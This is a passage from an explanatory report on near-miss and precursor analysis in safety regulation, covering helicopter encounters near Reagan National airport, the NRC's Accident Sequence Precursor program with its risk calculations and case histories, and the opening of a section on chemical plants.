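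Analysts watched a misleading measure, the rate at which airliners' collision-avoidance systems ordered evasive maneuvers. Near Reagan National the rate was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the systems give no such orders close to the ground, where landing airplanes met helicopters on Route 4. They do give milder traffic warnings at lower altitudes, and helicopters triggered 5,328 recorded warnings on airliners near the airport between 2021 and 2024. About half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to save the warnings for analysis, so this total is probably too low. ASIAS also compared airports without separating helicopters from other traffic, and Washington did not stand out.

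PSA Airlines had even less chance of spotting the pattern because it had no access to the FAA's radar counts. It studied its pilots' reports and recordings every month and found no sign of an increased risk of hitting a helicopter.

The working group had identified the dangerous location without a national analysis, which makes the failure to decide harder to excuse. The charting office refused the hotspot warning because it did not fit the chart's format. The surviving evidence suggests that nobody with authority ever gave the controllers a reasoned answer about Route 4. There may have been a good security argument for keeping the route, but no document shows that anyone weighed it against the risk of a collision.

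Better analysis might have helped the controllers make their case. In 2013 they had one frightening event and their own experience. A monthly count of close encounters would have made it much harder for a manager to treat that event as a fluke.

There is less evidence of a failure to act, in the sense of not carrying out a decision already made. The NTSB names the FAA's "failure to act on recommendations" among the probable causes, but it did not find that officials had decided to move the route and then neglected to do so. The main exception is the missing annual reviews, which the FAA had already committed to doing. Once the agency decided to close the route, it acted quickly. It restricted the airspace immediately after the crash and removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts on March 14, 2025, about six weeks later. Closing the route was therefore feasible, although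 67 deaths had made the inconvenience to helicopter operators much easier to accept.

### Changes after the collision

The NTSB had urged the FAA on March 11 to ban helicopters from that stretch whenever airplanes were using runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction on the same runway. The FAA's closure went further. By January 2026 the agency had removed Routes 4 and 6, created a new helicopter path with a defined width, and adjusted other routes and zones to keep them away from airliners.

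The FAA also began to use its data differently. In April 2025 it published a nationwide analysis of helicopter routes that counted close encounters by objective measures of distance. The analysis left out Washington, which was to have a separate study. In January 2026 the agency said it had done that study but had not yet given it to the NTSB. An internal audit of every helicopter chart followed in November 2025. The FAA planned to finish the resulting updates by October 29, 2026, and to publish stricter route-design rules that December.

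The Army's changes to its safety data were smaller. It began sending every near-miss report to the safety officer of the unit concerned, who must respond, and it let people mark reports as related to aviation. It also ordered checks of its aircraft's transponders, the devices that transmit their identity and altitude. These measures could make filed reports more useful, but they do little about helicopter crews who do not know they came close to an airliner.

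In its final report of January 2026, the NTSB recommended that the Army begin monitoring its helicopters' flight data and find out why its pilots so rarely file reports. It asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly notify everyone involved in one. A public database would let airlines, controllers and outside researchers look for patterns that the FAA had missed. It could draw on radar data, so airlines could keep their pilots' reports confidential.

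The Board asked for an independent panel to review the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organization. Some current and former staff had told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems, while controllers at the tower said they were comfortable reporting them. However, none of the 50 new recommendations would by itself guarantee that a manager answers a proposal like the one from 2013.

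### What one collision can establish

The Washington collision shows that an industry can record a hazard for years, in several databases, and still have the accident. It is hard to know how often the same programs have prevented accidents, because when an airline or the FAA removes a hazard in time, there is usually no way to tell whether it would have caused a crash.

ASIAS data led to 19 safety enhancements, according to Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought*, though that figure does not measure accidents avoided. McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* credits the program with dramatically improving American aviation safety, but the article comes from MITRE, which helps run the program.

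Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators searched for helicopters near Reagan National because a helicopter had just hit an airliner there. To know whether 15,214 encounters was an alarming number, an analyst in 2024 would have needed the same count from other busy airports with helicopter routes. Even for the 85 closest encounters, distance alone does not show how likely a collision was. At the same distance, the risk is much lower if both crews are watching each other than if neither is aware of the other.

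## How the nuclear regulator calculates how close an event came

Analysts could count close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near Washington, but they could not say how likely each one was to end in a collision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to estimate this kind of risk for power reactors. Since 1979, its Accident Sequence Precursor program has examined faults and disturbances at American reactors and estimated how likely each was to end in core damage, which means that the fuel overheats until it starts to break down. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so most sequences of events that lead to core damage involve losing the means of cooling the fuel.

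The estimates come from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists accident sequences and multiplies the probabilities of the steps in each to estimate how often they end in harm. The NRC has one for each plant. A typical sequence starts with an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, followed by the failures that would let the core overheat, such as those of the backup generators, the emergency pumps and the crew's attempts to restore cooling. Every step has a normal probability of failure, based largely on past experience with similar equipment.

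### From event reports to a short list

The program gets most of its events from legally required reports. A company that runs a reactor must tell the NRC about any event that departs from the terms of its license or that disables or weakens a safety function. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes compliance as "virtually absolute" because NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant and the penalties for concealment are severe.

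Companies do not usually have to report the failure of one pump or generator if others could have done the same job, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). Analysts partly make up for this by reading inspection reports and talking to the NRC's regional staff.

Reviewers at the Idaho National Laboratory first check each report against a list of criteria. They keep it if the reactor shut down with complications, if a serious initiating event occurred, or if a safety system failed. They also keep reports of any other event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 reports for 2024, of which the reviewers discarded 141.

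An NRC analyst examines the rest and can dismiss some without a detailed calculation. In December 2023, for example, electronic noise shut off an emergency cooling system at the Hatch plant in Georgia for about four hours. The plant's operating rules allowed that system to be out of service for 14 days, so the analyst judged the risk to be low.

### Two measures of closeness

If the event disturbed the reactor, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), which is the chance of core damage given the initiating event and the failures that occurred. In the plant's model, the analyst treats the initiating event and those failures as certain and leaves everything else at its normal probability of failing.

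Suppose a reactor with two backup generators loses outside power while one of them is broken. The other has a 2% chance of failing, and if it does, there is a 10% chance that the crew will not restore power before the core overheats. The conditional core damage probability (CCDP) is 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.002. If both generators had been working when the power went out, both would have had to fail, and the CCDP would have been 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.00004. The broken generator made core damage 50 times as likely.

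Even if the second generator started immediately in the actual event, the analyst leaves its failure probability at 2%, because one successful start is weak evidence that it would start every time. If analysts treated every success as certain, any event that ended without core damage would score zero.

Often a fault comes to light without disturbing the reactor, as when a routine test reveals that a pump has been broken for weeks. The analyst then calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP), which is the extra chance of core damage that the fault added over the time it lasted. Suppose the expected frequency of core damage is 1×10⁻⁵ a year when the pump works and 4×10⁻⁵ a year when it does not. If the pump was broken for 0.1 year, the calculation is:

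ΔCDP = (4×10⁻⁵ − 1×10⁻⁵) × 0.1 = 3×10⁻⁶

The fault added three chances in a million. If a test had revealed it after ten days, it would have added about 0.8 in a million. When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly while some of its safety equipment is already faulty, the analyst calculates both measures and records the higher one.

An event normally counts as a precursor if its CCDP or ΔCDP is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶). At one in a thousand (10⁻³) it becomes a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress.

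The threshold can be higher for initiating events, because the NRC does not want to count every ordinary reactor shutdown. It calculates the CCDP at the same plant for two standard disturbances that the crew cannot reverse: losing the main supply of water that carries heat away, and losing the condenser that turns used steam back into water. If either result is above one in a million, the higher one becomes the threshold.

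The threshold can exclude events that seem quite serious. In March 2024 a transformer caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, and half of the safety equipment lost its outside power. The analyst calculated a CCDP of 6×10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8×10⁻⁵, so the fire did not count as a precursor, although a lasting fault with half the fire's score would have.

### When the NRC uses an inspection finding instead

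Many precursors never go through this calculation. When poor performance by a company contributed to a fault, NRC inspectors rate the fault under a separate procedure and give it a color:

| Inspection finding | ΔCDP | Precursor? |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 10⁻⁶ | No |
| White | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| Yellow | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| Red | 10⁻⁴ or more | Yes |

The precursor program normally adopts the color of an inspection finding as its own result, provided that the reactor did not shut down unexpectedly and the inspectors accounted for any other equipment that was out of service at the same time. Eight of the ten precursors for 2024 came from inspection findings. Adopting the color saves work but loses detail, since one White finding may represent nearly ten times as much risk as another.

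Inspectors generally assess a company's failings one at a time, so precursor analysts have to look for faults that overlapped. Suppose one of a plant's two backup generators fails its monthly test and turns out to have been broken since the previous test. If the crew took the other generator out of service for five days during that month, the plant had no working backup generator for those days.

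The plant's model already allows for a normal amount of maintenance, so analysts try not to count it again. In the NRC's example, a generator is out of service for maintenance 1.48% of the time, or about 32 hours in three months. If a second generator was out for maintenance for only 15 hours while the first was broken, the normal allowance covers the overlap. If the second was out for seven days during a 15-day fault in the first, the analyst has to calculate those days separately.

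A second analyst and at least one manager check the result. If the event is a precursor, the company has 30 days to comment. Until 2024 companies could comment only on events scoring at least 10⁻⁴. The company may point to a backup system that the analyst overlooked, but it must document that the crew had procedures and training for using that system at the time of the event. The NRC then publishes the analysis and sends it to the company to learn from.

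### The relief valve at South Texas

On October 5, 2024, a relief valve failed to open during a test on unit 1 of the South Texas Project nuclear plant. The valve releases steam from the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. If the plant's normal and auxiliary cooling both fail, operators can pump fresh water into the reactor and let the heated water out through the relief valves, a last resort called "feed and bleed".

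The company found a loose fastener on a wire leading to the valve. The fault dated from November 2021, when workers installed a replacement part, so for about three years operators could not have opened the valve from the control room. Because inspectors had not identified any poor performance by the company, the NRC carried out its own analysis.

Hunter (2025), in *Final ASP Analysis*, counted only one year of the fault, the maximum that the NRC's handbook allows. The plant's second relief valve was also out of service for about 36 hours that year, for tests and maintenance, so Hunter split the year into 8,724 hours with one valve unavailable and 36 hours with both unavailable. He also made several corrections to the plant's model. For example, after reviewing calculations of how heat and water would flow through the reactor, he changed the model so that one open valve would be enough for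 feed and bleed.

He then set the valve to "failed" and ran the model. About half the added risk came from one sequence, in which a hurricane with winds of 130 to 156 miles an hour cuts off outside power. The reactor shuts down and the backup generators start, but the auxiliary cooling pumps fail, and so does feed and bleed.

The model gave a ΔCDP of 5.6×10⁻⁷, which was below the threshold. But it did not cover fires inside the plant, so Hunter took figures from the company's fire model. In that model, the frequency of core damage from fires was 6.3×10⁻⁷ a year and would rise by 78% if the valve could not open. Over one year, this increase added 4.9×10⁻⁷ to the ΔCDP.

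Hunter also searched for other events at unit 1 during the same year and found six. Four were equipment faults that mattered to the total: three in systems that supply cooling water, and one in an emergency pump. The components of the estimate were as follows:

| Part of the estimate | ΔCDP |
|---|---|
| Valve failed, second valve available (8,724 hours) | 4.9×10⁻⁷ |
| Valve failed, second valve also unavailable (36 hours) | 0.8×10⁻⁷ |
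| Fires, from the company's model | 4.9×10⁻⁷ |
| Four other equipment faults during the same year | 14×10⁻⁷ |
| Total | about 25×10⁻⁷ |

The total of 2.5×10⁻⁶, published as 3×10⁻⁶, made the event a precursor. The 36 hours without either valve account for about 13% of the risk from the first two rows, though they were 0.4% of the year. Each of those hours was nearly 40 times as dangerous as an hour with one valve available. This is why analysts look carefully for overlapping faults.

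The published figure overstates the danger of the loose wire. By Hunter's figures, the four other faults would have added about 1.3×10⁻⁶ even if the valve had worked perfectly. That is more than half of the total, although none of the four reached the threshold by itself. The valve contributed about 1.1×10⁻⁶, just above the threshold. The one-year limit, however, lowers the figure, because the valve had been faulty for three years.

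In the sixth event, on July 24, 2024, unit 1 lost its outside power and shut down automatically. All three backup generators and all four auxiliary cooling pumps started. Nobody yet knew that the relief valve was faulty. The loss of power was an initiating event, so the analysts calculated a CCDP of 3.6×10⁻⁶. With a working valve, it would have been 3.0×10⁻⁶. The NRC lists this event as a separate precursor, so Hunter left it out of the valve's total to avoid counting it twice.

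*Transmittal of Final South Texas Project, Unit 1, Accident Sequence Precursor Report* (Byrd, 2025) describes a review that took several months. The company reported the valve fault on December 23, 2024, and received a preliminary analysis on January 24, 2025. In February it replied that the analysis did not mention an additional outside power line that its crews were trained to use. The NRC sent the company the final result, still 3×10⁻⁶, on June 17.

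### Adding up the probabilities

In its early years the program also tried to estimate how often core damage would occur across the industry. American power reactors had only one severe core damage accident between 1969 and 1979, at Three Mile Island, so analysts used precursors instead. They examined about 19,400 event reports from those years and selected 169 precursors. They then added up the precursors' estimated probabilities of core damage and divided the total by the number of reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year).

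The result was 2.3×10⁻³ per reactor-year, or about one severe accident for every 430 reactor-years. For 1980 and 1981 the estimate was 1.6×10⁻⁴.

Adding the probabilities in this way can count the same risk more than once. Suppose only one sequence of failures can damage a reactor's core: outside power fails, the single backup generator fails, and the crew does not restore power in time. Outside power fails once every ten years. The generator is broken 1% of the time, and each fault lasts a tenth of a year. The crew fails once in 100 attempts. The true frequency of core damage is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, so the expected number of accidents in 1,000 reactor-years is 0.01.

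Over the same 1,000 reactor-years, outside power should fail about 100 times and the generator should break about 100 times. On one occasion the two should coincide. An analyst who scored all of these events would get roughly the following totals:

| Event | Number | Probability assigned to each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power fails, generator works | 99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Power fails, generator is broken | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
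| Generator is broken, power does not fail | 99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The three rows add up to 0.03, three times the true figure, because they all count the same accident. The first row gives the estimated chance that the generator would have been broken when the power failed, and the third gives the estimated chance that the power would have failed while the generator was broken. Any one row alone would have given the right answer. In a sequence with more barriers, the same accident can be counted even more times.

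Other errors push the estimate down. The program leaves out events below its threshold, and it cannot score sequences missing from its models. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the simple sum with other estimation methods, using precursors from 1990 to 1993. According to the paper, any claim about bias is purely theoretical. Nobody knows the true frequency of core damage, so the methods cannot be checked against it.

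The program's reports on 1984 to 1986 showed how many precursors fell into each range of probability but gave no industry-wide average. The NRC still publishes a yearly sum called the ASP index, but presents it as the average risk from precursors at a plant, not as a forecast of accidents. A few bad events can make up most of this index too. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total.

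### What the number depends on

Analysts can score an event properly only if the model contains the sequences that the event belongs to. The first models covered just four initiating events, and analysts had to construct special sequences for events that did not fit. For 1990, Sattison reports 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that analysts found impractical to assess or had too little information about. He argues that an event that does not fit the model is a useful warning that the model may be inadequate.

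Today's models are much more complete, but most still omit fires or floods inside the plant. In 2018, analysts began including earthquakes in the calculation for every lasting fault, and in 2020 they added high winds. High winds accounted for 59% of the calculated risk for the South Texas valve. An analyst following the procedure in 2019 would have left them out and calculated less than half the risk.

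The model also depends on good failure data. In the early studies, analysts estimated the chance that a system would fail by dividing the number of times it had failed by the number of times it had been needed, in tests or in actual events. This works well for a pump with 20 failures in 2,000 starts, but badly for equipment that has hardly ever failed. A single plant may have too few failures to support any estimate. Combining the records of many plants provides more data but hides differences between them.

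In Hunter's analysis, the 5% and 95% limits for the 8,724 hours with one valve unavailable were 3.6×10⁻⁸ and 1.5×10⁻⁶, a range of about fortyfold. That range reflects uncertainty about the model's inputs but does not account for sequences the model leaves out.

Human behavior is particularly hard to model. Crews repair equipment and improvise, so a model that omits these actions will overstate the danger. In a letter asking a company to review preliminary results, NRC staff acknowledged that their estimates could be too high for some sequences because the basic models did not yet include certain backup equipment and recovery actions.

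Crews can also make an accident worse. At the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in June 1985, the main water supply to the steam generators failed, and an operator's mistake then cut off the emergency supply. Afterward, an analyst could enter the mistake as a failure that had occurred. Assigning a probability to a mistake that nobody has made yet is much harder, and the score for every event depends on such probabilities.

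Shared causes present a similar problem, as at the imaginary fuel depot. In May 1974, all three emergency feedwater pumps at the Turkey Point plant in Florida failed to start in a test. Somebody had overtightened the packing on two of them, and the third had an unrelated fault. If each pump failed independently once in 100 attempts, all three would fail together only once in a million.

When one of several similar machines fails, an analyst therefore has to ask whether the others might have the same defect. In the earlier example with two generators, the second had a 2% chance of failing. If bad fuel had caused the first to fail and the second used the same fuel, that chance might be 20% or more, which would raise the CCDP at least tenfold. Failures with a shared cause are rare, so analysts have little data for estimating this probability.

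### Ranking events

The program has a partial defense against these criticisms, because measuring absolute risk is not its main purpose. Travers (1999), in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, told the NRC's commissioners that its primary objective was to identify, document and rank the most significant events. A ranking can be right even when all the probabilities are wrong, for example if the models overstate every one of them by a factor of three.

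This defense works only for errors that affect all events about equally. If one plant's model includes fires and another's does not, similar faults at the two may receive quite different scores. Such errors partly cancel out in an industry-wide average, but they can easily put two events in the wrong order. Sattison thought the crude early models were adequate for estimating risk across the industry. Ranking events requires more accuracy about each plant, and when the program shifted its attention to individual precursors in the mid-1980s, it adopted models that distinguished between types of plant.

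The thresholds are also absolute numbers. The South Texas valve scored 0.56 in a million without fires, 1.1 with fires, and about 2.5 with the overlapping faults, so whether it counted as a precursor depended on what Hunter included. The ranking is much more reliable for events whose scores are far apart. The program's scores range from one in a million to about four in ten, so a tenfold error would not change the order of events at opposite ends of that range.

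## What the nuclear precursor record caught and missed

On September 24, 1977, a false signal cut off part of the feedwater at Davis-Besse, a nearly new reactor in Ohio. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened to let out steam, as it should have, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped and the emergency pumps started. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer climbing, concluded that the reactor had too much water, and turned the pumps off. But boiling water in the reactor was pushing the level up. After about 20 minutes the operators realized what had happened and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% power, and its fuel was unharmed.

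On March 28, 1979, unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater while running at nearly full power. Its relief valve stuck open too, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps for the same reason. This time nobody stopped the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

Babcock & Wilcox had designed both the Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island reactors, and some of its engineers had understood the Davis-Besse event. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recounted in *The Need for Change* (1979) that Joseph Kelly, who had looked into the event, proposed in November 1977 that the company tell operators to leave the pumps running. In February 1978 his colleague Bert Dunn warned that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. Another department worried that the new instructions might cause a different problem.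 The question went unanswered for months, and no new instructions reached the plants before the accident. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had separately shown how the water level could mislead operators. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, took his worries about Davis-Besse to two of the agency's commissioners days before the accident.

Three Mile Island also had its own warning before the accident. On March 29, 1978, a day after unit 2 first started up, its relief valve stuck open. The owner then installed a control-room light, but it showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close. During the accident, the operators took the light as evidence that the valve was shut.

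Before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC already had a recommendation that might have helped. In September 1978, a committee reviewing the agency's first large probabilistic risk assessment, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, urged it to use the same methods to analyze precursors "as they appear." Oak Ridge National Laboratory began that work on June 15, 1979, eleven weeks after the accident. The Rogovin report, from a later NRC inquiry into the accident, called for the agency and the industry to evaluate operating experience systematically.

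### The first study and the industry's reply

Minarick and Kukielka published the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They reviewed 529 event reports in detail, identified the 169 precursors for 1969 to 1979, and estimated that 52 of them had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to severe core damage. Human error played a part in about 38% of the significant events.

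Even with hindsight, the method did not make the Davis-Besse event stand out. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an internal NRC memo, ranks the 52 events by probability. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse is 44th, just above the one-in-a-thousand cutoff, and the one at Three Mile Island in March 1978 is 50th. The scores are probably low because the method assumed that the emergency pumps would work. Minogue acknowledges that risk models could predict the equipment failures at Three Mile Island but did not model well an operator choosing the wrong action. Kelly and Dunn had noticed that danger by reading about what the Davis-Besse crew did.

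Minarick and Kukielka estimated that severe core damage had occurred at a rate of 1.7×10⁻³ to 4.5×10⁻³ per reactor-year, a range that includes the 2.3×10⁻³ Sattison later quoted. With about 70 reactors operating, this would mean an accident in the United States every three to eight years. The Three Mile Island accident accounted for about half of the estimate.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had founded after the accident, replied that the estimate was up to 30 times too high. It argued that the study had left out equipment that could have prevented core damage, exaggerated how often safety systems failed, and given operators too little credit for improvising. Minogue's comparison shows where the two sides disagreed most:

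| | First study | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry cable fire, 1975 | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco loss of instruments, 1978 | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| Core damage per reactor-year, all events | 4.5×10⁻³ | 7.6×10⁻⁴ |
| Core damage per reactor-year, without these three | 8×10⁻⁴ | 1.2×10⁻⁴ |

Although the Three Mile Island accident had actually happened, INPO counted it as 0.27 of an accident by spreading it over about 1,500 reactor-years of experience. These included years outside the study, which INPO did not search for other precursors. INPO also gave the plants credit for improvements made after the accident, which were a good reason to expect fewer accidents in the 1980s but did not change the risk in the 1970s. On a like-for-like basis, the NRC put the difference at a factor of four to seven.

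INPO was right, though, that the analysts did not know the plants well enough. The owner of the small La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin pointed out that the analysts had misunderstood its backup cooling. When Oak Ridge corrected the mistake, the score of one event fell by a factor of 150, from 0.018 to 0.00012. An NRC advisory committee expected large disagreements to persist even if both sides used equally detailed models, because so much depended on judgment.

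The two sides assessed the same two events, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 100 for Browns Ferry and about 700 for Rancho Seco. Nobody could settle the disagreement by waiting for more accidents.

### Fewer precursors

Later volumes in the series reported 58 precursors for 1980 and 1981, 109 for 1982 and 1983 (Forester), 48 for 1984 and 63 for 1985. The number then fell sharply, and Travers reported only five for 1997, the fewest since 1970. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2005) reported a rise after the turn of the century. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) and Hunter's report for 2024 reported another decline.

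| Period | Precursors | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 169 | 15 |
| 1980–1981 | 58 | 29 |
| 1982–1983 | 109 | 55 |
| 1984 | 48 | 48 |
| 1985 | 63 | 63 |
| 1997 | 5 | 5 |
| 2001–2004 (fiscal years, some results preliminary) | 74 | 19 |
| 2009–2018 | 138 | 14 |
| 2015–2024 | 74 | 7 |

The last two periods overlap, and the definition of a precursor is not the same in every row. Still, the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the fewest in any ten-year period of the program's history.

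Significant precursors, events with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to core damage, have become much rarer. The first study counted 52, and analysts provisionally counted eight for 1980 and 1981. Reyes lists seven between June 1985 and September 2005, the last at Davis-Besse in 2002. There were no more through the end of 2018.

For 2024, the reviewers sent 24 event reports for analysis, and nine were precursors. The tenth was a backup generator that failed a test at the Waterford plant. The company had not filed an event report about it, so a program that relied only on those reports would have missed it. Hunter counts 16 precursors involving failed backup generators in three years, equal to the record set in 1990–1992.

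The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on June 16, 2026. A Federal Register notice (2026) published the same day stated that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence". Those criteria include significant precursors, so there were no significant precursors that year.

The program's scope has both narrowed and widened over the years. Since 1988 it has excluded ordinary shutdowns. Around 2000, analysts began considering every lasting fault, including those that would matter only in a fire, flood or earthquake, and this added 23 precursors by 2004. In 2018 the NRC rewrote its screening criteria so that reviewers could discard more reports at the first step.

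The NRC has also tried to economize. When its commissioners moved the precursor program to the agency's research office in 1998, they told the office not to spend "scarce resources" on events that posed little risk. Since 2006, analysts have used inspectors' ratings instead of their own calculations where possible. In 2016, the NRC ended a separate program that tracked trends across the industry.

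### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through cracked nozzles, the tubes through which the control rods enter the vessel. The acid had eaten through the lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the water.

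NRC analysts calculated that a combination of faults at Davis-Besse had increased the probability of core damage by 6×10⁻³. If the lining of the reactor vessel head had burst, debris might have clogged the sump that supplies water to the emergency pumps, which also had a design defect. Since the mid-1980s only one event had received a higher score, a loss of feedwater at the same plant in June 1985. The NRC issued the final analysis in March 2005, three years after the damage to the vessel head was discovered.

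Between December 2000 and November 2001, nine other American reactors had reported similar nozzle cracks or leaks, beginning with Oconee in South Carolina. Precursor analysts had not finished scoring those events by September 2005. Their models were designed for equipment that either works or fails, such as pumps and valves, and the analysts still had to work out how likely a slowly growing crack was to break a nozzle.

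The earlier cracks still served as a warning to engineers, even though the program that was supposed to score them was years behind. Without waiting for a risk score, NRC engineers recognized that the leaks at Oconee could occur elsewhere, and in August 2001 the agency asked the owners of similar reactors about their inspections. That request led to the inspection that found the hole.

The warning nearly came too late because the NRC let Davis-Besse put off its inspection. The agency had wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001, and its staff had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. The company persuaded the NRC to let the reactor run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had agreed largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The company had also given the NRC misleading information about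 its past inspections.

Evidence of the corrosion had been accumulating for years. Workers had repeatedly found boric acid on the lid, and rust-colored particles had clogged the filters of radiation monitors. These were precursors in the broad sense, but the plant's staff treated them as maintenance problems. A program that starts from event reports is unlikely to find a danger if nobody considers it an event.

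### Le Blayais and Fukushima

On the night of December 27, 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the flood defenses of the Le Blayais nuclear plant, near Bordeaux, France. The water reached basement rooms at two of the four reactors and disabled emergency pumps and part of the cooling-water supply. The storm also cut some of the plant's outside power. The remaining equipment kept the reactors cool, but one flood had disabled several barriers that were supposed to be independent. The plant's owner, Électricité de France, raised the defenses and reassessed the flood risk at its other sites.

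On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The backup generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 meters high swept over the site, whose owner had planned for about six. The water flooded the basements that held most of the generators and electrical switchgear, and three reactor cores melted.

The Le Blayais flood was a good precursor for what happens after water enters a plant, but not for how high a tsunami can be on the coast of Japan, since it was caused by a storm on an estuary. It could have prompted Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, to move some generators uphill or seal the rooms that housed them. In *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, Acton and Hibbs (2012) argue that the plant could have survived if TEPCO and the Japanese regulator had followed the best international practice, including the improvements European plants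 made after Le Blayais.

TEPCO also had warnings from within Japan. In 2006 a study group that included the Japanese regulator found that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. In 2008 the company's own engineers calculated that waves of up to 15.7 meters were possible. Managers doubted the assumptions behind the figure and asked for more research. Foreign experience might have strengthened the engineers' case, but a French flood seems unlikely to have persuaded managers who had not accepted their own engineers' calculation.

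Risk models provided little support for such warnings. Before 2011, Japan did not require plants to include tsunamis in a probabilistic risk assessment. In the United States, Reyes acknowledged in 2005 that the models used to score precursors did not explicitly cover fires, floods and other external hazards, and the NRC had extended the models to include them at only a handful of plants. The American program covers only American events, so its analysts would not have scored Le Blayais.

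Reyes found that about 26% of the precursors from 1993 to 2004 involved an initiating event or type of failure that the plant's own risk model did not explicitly include. Identifying these omissions is one of the program's most useful results because it shows engineers where their models are incomplete, but the program can reveal only gaps that an event has already exposed.

After Fukushima, the NRC had every American plant check its flood defenses. Of the 90 precursors from 2009 to 2018 that involved lasting faults, 19 concerned floods and eight concerned fires. The checks probably account for many of the flood cases. If so, those faults already existed, and people found them only because the disaster in Japan prompted them to look.

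### Safer plants or fewer reports

The fall in the number of precursors could mean that plants have become safer, or that companies report less and analysts count differently. Companies do file far fewer reports. Reviewers had about 4,100 a year to read in 1980 and 1981, compared with 253 in 2018 and 165 in 2024. A new reporting rule in 1984 removed many minor faults from the total.

The drop in reporting explains less of the decline in precursors than its size suggests. Between 1980–1981 and 2024, the number of reports fell by 96%, while the number of precursors fell by about two thirds, from 29 a year to ten. About one report in 140 described a precursor in the early period, compared with one in 18 in 2024, so most of the reports that disappeared must have been about trivial events.

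The most serious events give the best evidence of real improvement, because a small change in the counting rules is unlikely to exclude an event far above the threshold. Between 1999 and 2018, the NRC found a statistically significant fall in the number of precursors with at least a one-in-ten-thousand chance of core damage. Analysts were considering more kinds of hazard by the end of that period, which should have raised the count.

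The more recent figures are less informative. Hunter found no significant trend from 2015 to 2024 and took the absence of any increase as a sign that the companies' safety efforts and the NRC's oversight are working. But the period had only 74 events, too few to support that conclusion. If they were split into two five-year periods, a simple test would detect a difference only if the split were about 46 to 28 or wider, so risk could have risen by half without being detected.

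The NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Those ratings depend heavily on the same inspections that now supply most of the precursors, so a problem that inspectors overlooked would be missing from both the ratings and the precursor record.

The count for a given year can also be low because nobody has yet found that year's faults. In 2001 engineers at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin discovered a design flaw that could have disabled all the emergency feedwater pumps at both reactors. It had existed since the plant was built around 1970. Analysts gave it a score of about 7×10⁻⁴ for a single year. The flaw was just as dangerous in 1997, but it was not among the five precursors for that year. Of the 90 lasting faults that the NRC counted from 2009 to 2018, 23 had existed for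 at least ten years.

Researchers outside the regulators have built their own databases, partly because official records are scattered and often confidential. Ayoub, Stankovski and colleagues (2021), in *Precursors and startling lessons*, analyzed about 1,250 safety-related events at nuclear plants worldwide. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 175 accidents and ranked them by cost. They found that the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million had fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. This supports the view that plants have become safer, and it does not rely on the NRC's models or thresholds. Cost is a crude measure, though, because an accident can be expensive without coming close to melting a core.

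In the same data, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined, so a falling accident count is a poor guide to total harm.

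## Near-miss management in chemical plants

The chemical industry has no equivalent of the system for American power reactors, whose operators all report faults to one regulator that scores them by one method. According to *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006), the main federal rule on chemical accidents covered about 15,000 American sites. They range from refineries to food warehouses cooled with ammonia and waterworks that use chlorine, so no single risk model could cover them all.

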